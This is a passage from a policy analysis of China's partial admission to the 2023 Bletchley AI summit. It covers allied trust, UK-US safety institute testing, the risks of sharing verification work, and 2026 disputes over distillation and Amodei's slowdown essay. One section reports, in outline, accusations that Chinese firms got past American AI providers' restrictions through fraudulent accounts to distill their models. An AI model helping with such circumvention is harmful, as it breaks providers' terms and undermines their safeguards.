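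The clearest sign of a concession is that the declaration refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms but not to democracy. The G7, by contrast, asked developers not to build or release systems that "undermine democratic values", and listed threats to those values among the risks they should test for. China would have been an obvious objector, but so would Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The drafts from before the invitation, with each government's comments, would show who objected to what, or whether Britain had left the word out from the start.

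Even if China's signature weakened the declaration, the allies still had a stronger text, because the G7 had already published its code of conduct. A Bletchley summit of allies alone might have repeated the code, or perhaps turned some of its instructions into duties for governments, though the testing statement suggests that the allies weren't ready to go far.

### Whether allies trusted Britain less

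The United States sent Vice President Harris to the summit, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also came. Allies who resented China's invitation might have sent junior people instead. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, which Gill wrote for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, concluded that Sunak appeared to have "ridden out the controversy" over China.

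Other attendance was weaker. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other G7 head of government to come in person, and Gill notes that key delegates confirmed very late. But leaders skip summits for many reasons, and none of the absentees publicly blamed China's invitation. The closest comparison is the leaders' session at Seoul, which did not include China, but the leaders met by video, so attending took very little effort.

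Britain had some tension with the United States, though apparently over who was leading on AI. The Americans announced their own safety institute in the week of the summit, and people debated whether they had upstaged their hosts. Gill thought that other governments had "humoured" Britain's ambition to lead as much as they had embraced it. That is a reason not to read too much into good attendance, since a government can be polite about a summit without trusting the host more.

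Later cooperation between governments is better evidence. Gina Raimondo shared a stage with the Chinese vice-minister at Bletchley, where she committed the United States to a formal partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes. She recalled this at the signing in April 2024, calling the agreement "the culmination of that commitment" (Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). Michelle Donelan signed for Britain on 1 April, and her statement to MPs also presents the agreement as follow-through on Bletchley (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

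The two governments intended to do the following, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024):

- develop a shared approach to testing models, including the methods and software behind the tests
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- work together on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of their laws and contracts

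The institutes' joint tests went further than planned, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before each was released. The American government would probably not have let its institute do this if it had regarded Britain as careless with secrets.

The work continued after the British and American institutes changed their names and both countries changed governments. The AI Security Institute wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and praised its "successful collaboration" with its American counterpart. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with both institutes, including research with the British one on how to test for high-risk capabilities. In May 2026 Britain signed an agreement with Australia, another backer of the testing statement, to share findings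 on AI capabilities and develop best practice for tests (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*).

This makes a serious breach of trust very unlikely, though a small one is still possible. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the 1940s, so their relationship could easily survive a disagreement over the guest list. Japan, which reportedly had the strongest objections, would be a better test. It backed the testing statement and helped found the Network, but it would probably have wanted to do both even if it was annoyed with Britain.

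There is no public evidence that any ally withheld information because of the invitation, but such evidence would mostly be secret. It might include messages between the allies and London in August and September 2023, or a list of requests for test results that partners had refused. Britain normally sends government files to its National Archives after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until 2043 or later. A parliamentary committee could ask the AI Security Institute about any refused requests much sooner.

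### What technical cooperation can give away

Allies had less reason to worry about the sessions that China attended than about joint technical work. The distinction that Bucknall and colleagues draw between "coordination" and "collaboration" helps explain why. In coordination, governments state shared views or pursue the same goal separately, while in collaboration they do something together. They cite the Seoul Ministerial Statement as coordination and a joint test by the American and British institutes as collaboration. By this definition the Bletchley Declaration was coordination, and China could learn little from it that wasn't public.

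Collaboration is riskier, partly because safety research can also make models more capable. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the model both safer and more useful. A government that shared such an advance with a rival would also be helping the rival build a better product.

Bucknall and colleagues thought verification was one of the safer research subjects, because it mostly confirms claims a country has already made. If a government says a data centre contains 10,000 advanced chips, an inspector who counts them learns nothing about how to build a better model. But the inspector might notice how the site is protected against intruders, and a country that helped design the inspection equipment might hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to cheat.

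They suggest ways to reduce both dangers. Governments can limit in advance what inspectors may observe. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets members fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Governments can also develop the equipment in public and pay outsiders to find flaws in it.

Shared protocols, the other subject Bucknall and colleagues favoured, mostly put existing knowledge into a common form, so the danger is more political than technical. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards in place of domestic ones. The researchers write that this lets Chinese organisations justify imposing standards on foreign companies after China has pushed those standards through an international body, though they add that such misuse is the exception.

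How sensitive a model test is depends on what it measures. A test for false or biased answers reveals nothing about weapons, but measuring a model's ability to attack computer networks may require secret knowledge.

These are judgements about types of work, and the researchers did not measure what any project had leaked. Someone could study this in Singapore's red-teaming work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence by finding out what each side knew before the project, what it learned, and whether its later models improved as a result.

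Scientists have been cooperating for years without waiting for their governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Keeping Chinese officials out of a summit session would not have changed this cooperation.

Britain's division of the summit fits this research fairly well, but it was probably stricter than necessary, because some work on protocols and verification would also have been safe to share.

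### The dispute over copying American models

By 2026 American companies were accusing Chinese companies of obtaining capabilities by distilling American models without permission, which had nothing to do with summits. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the law and policy website Just Security, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

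On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, and said they were acting "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies said companies sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorised access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for developer teams to share.

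Two of the four had been involved in the summits. Alibaba was a guest at Bletchley, and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu. Neither company had promised anything about distillation at Bletchley or Seoul, so the accusation doesn't show that they broke a promise made there, though Truss might well have felt vindicated by it.

China rejected the charges. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, and said that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The technique is common, but the American complaint was about fake accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry didn't address in its reported statement. The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing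 had already made a counter-accusation in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

The dispute weakens one security argument against inviting China. If the American accusations are true, Chinese companies gained valuable capabilities by using commercial products, and a stricter guest list at Bletchley would not have stopped them. But the dispute also strengthens another argument, because a government that believes its rival's companies are stealing from its own will be less willing to share the techniques that testers use to get the best performance from a model.

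### Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay

Four days after the advisory, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down for safety reasons. He wrote that a global slowdown would "require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

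From Beijing's point of view, Amodei was asking China to cooperate on a slowdown while the United States held it back. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that its real aim was to curb Chinese AI (reported in The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

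These replies do not mean that Beijing dismissed the risks. Castillo and Chan also report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The day after the foreign ministry's reply, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). Beijing objected to an American company proposing safety measures together with restrictions on China, much the same complaint it had made about chips in 2023.

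Washington was not especially keen on Amodei's plan either. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down calls for his administration to slow AI development.

Less than two weeks after Guo's reply, the two governments agreed on their regular AI dialogue and incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported. Public anger in September was therefore a poor guide to whether Beijing would hold talks later that month. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had said that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that the two presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI was a risk to both countries.

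### Whether partial admission put China off

The disputes of 2026 were about American companies, chips and accusations of theft. China's published complaints did not mention Bletchley, so they are poor evidence of how Britain's partial invitation affected Chinese trust.

China's dealings with Britain are more relevant, and they show little sign of a lasting grievance. Chinese state media complained about the terms before the summit, but China still attended. A year later, a new Beijing institute hosted a meeting on AI safety with the British institute. China kept its place in the scientific report and signed the declarations at Paris and New Delhi, although it knew by then that the allies were testing models without it.

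China did not sign at Seoul, so in one respect it had become less willing to cooperate. One possible reason is resentment at having spent the second day of Bletchley outside the main meeting. But China's growing confidence and the more demanding Seoul text could explain the refusal even if Beijing had not resented its treatment in Britain.

Beijing may prefer talks in which it takes part as an equal. In its statement on distillation, the commerce ministry said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. Chinese officials use such phrases constantly, so this one may mean very little. But bilateral talks give China an equal place, which Bletchley did not, and have produced China's most concrete agreements on AI risk.

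To find out whether partial admission did any harm, researchers would need to know what Britain proposed to China after 2023 and how China answered. They could start with a list of the two governments' meetings on AI and the rank of the people who attended. If China had begun sending lower-ranking officials, or had turned down technical work with Britain that it accepted with countries such as Singapore, that would suggest harm.
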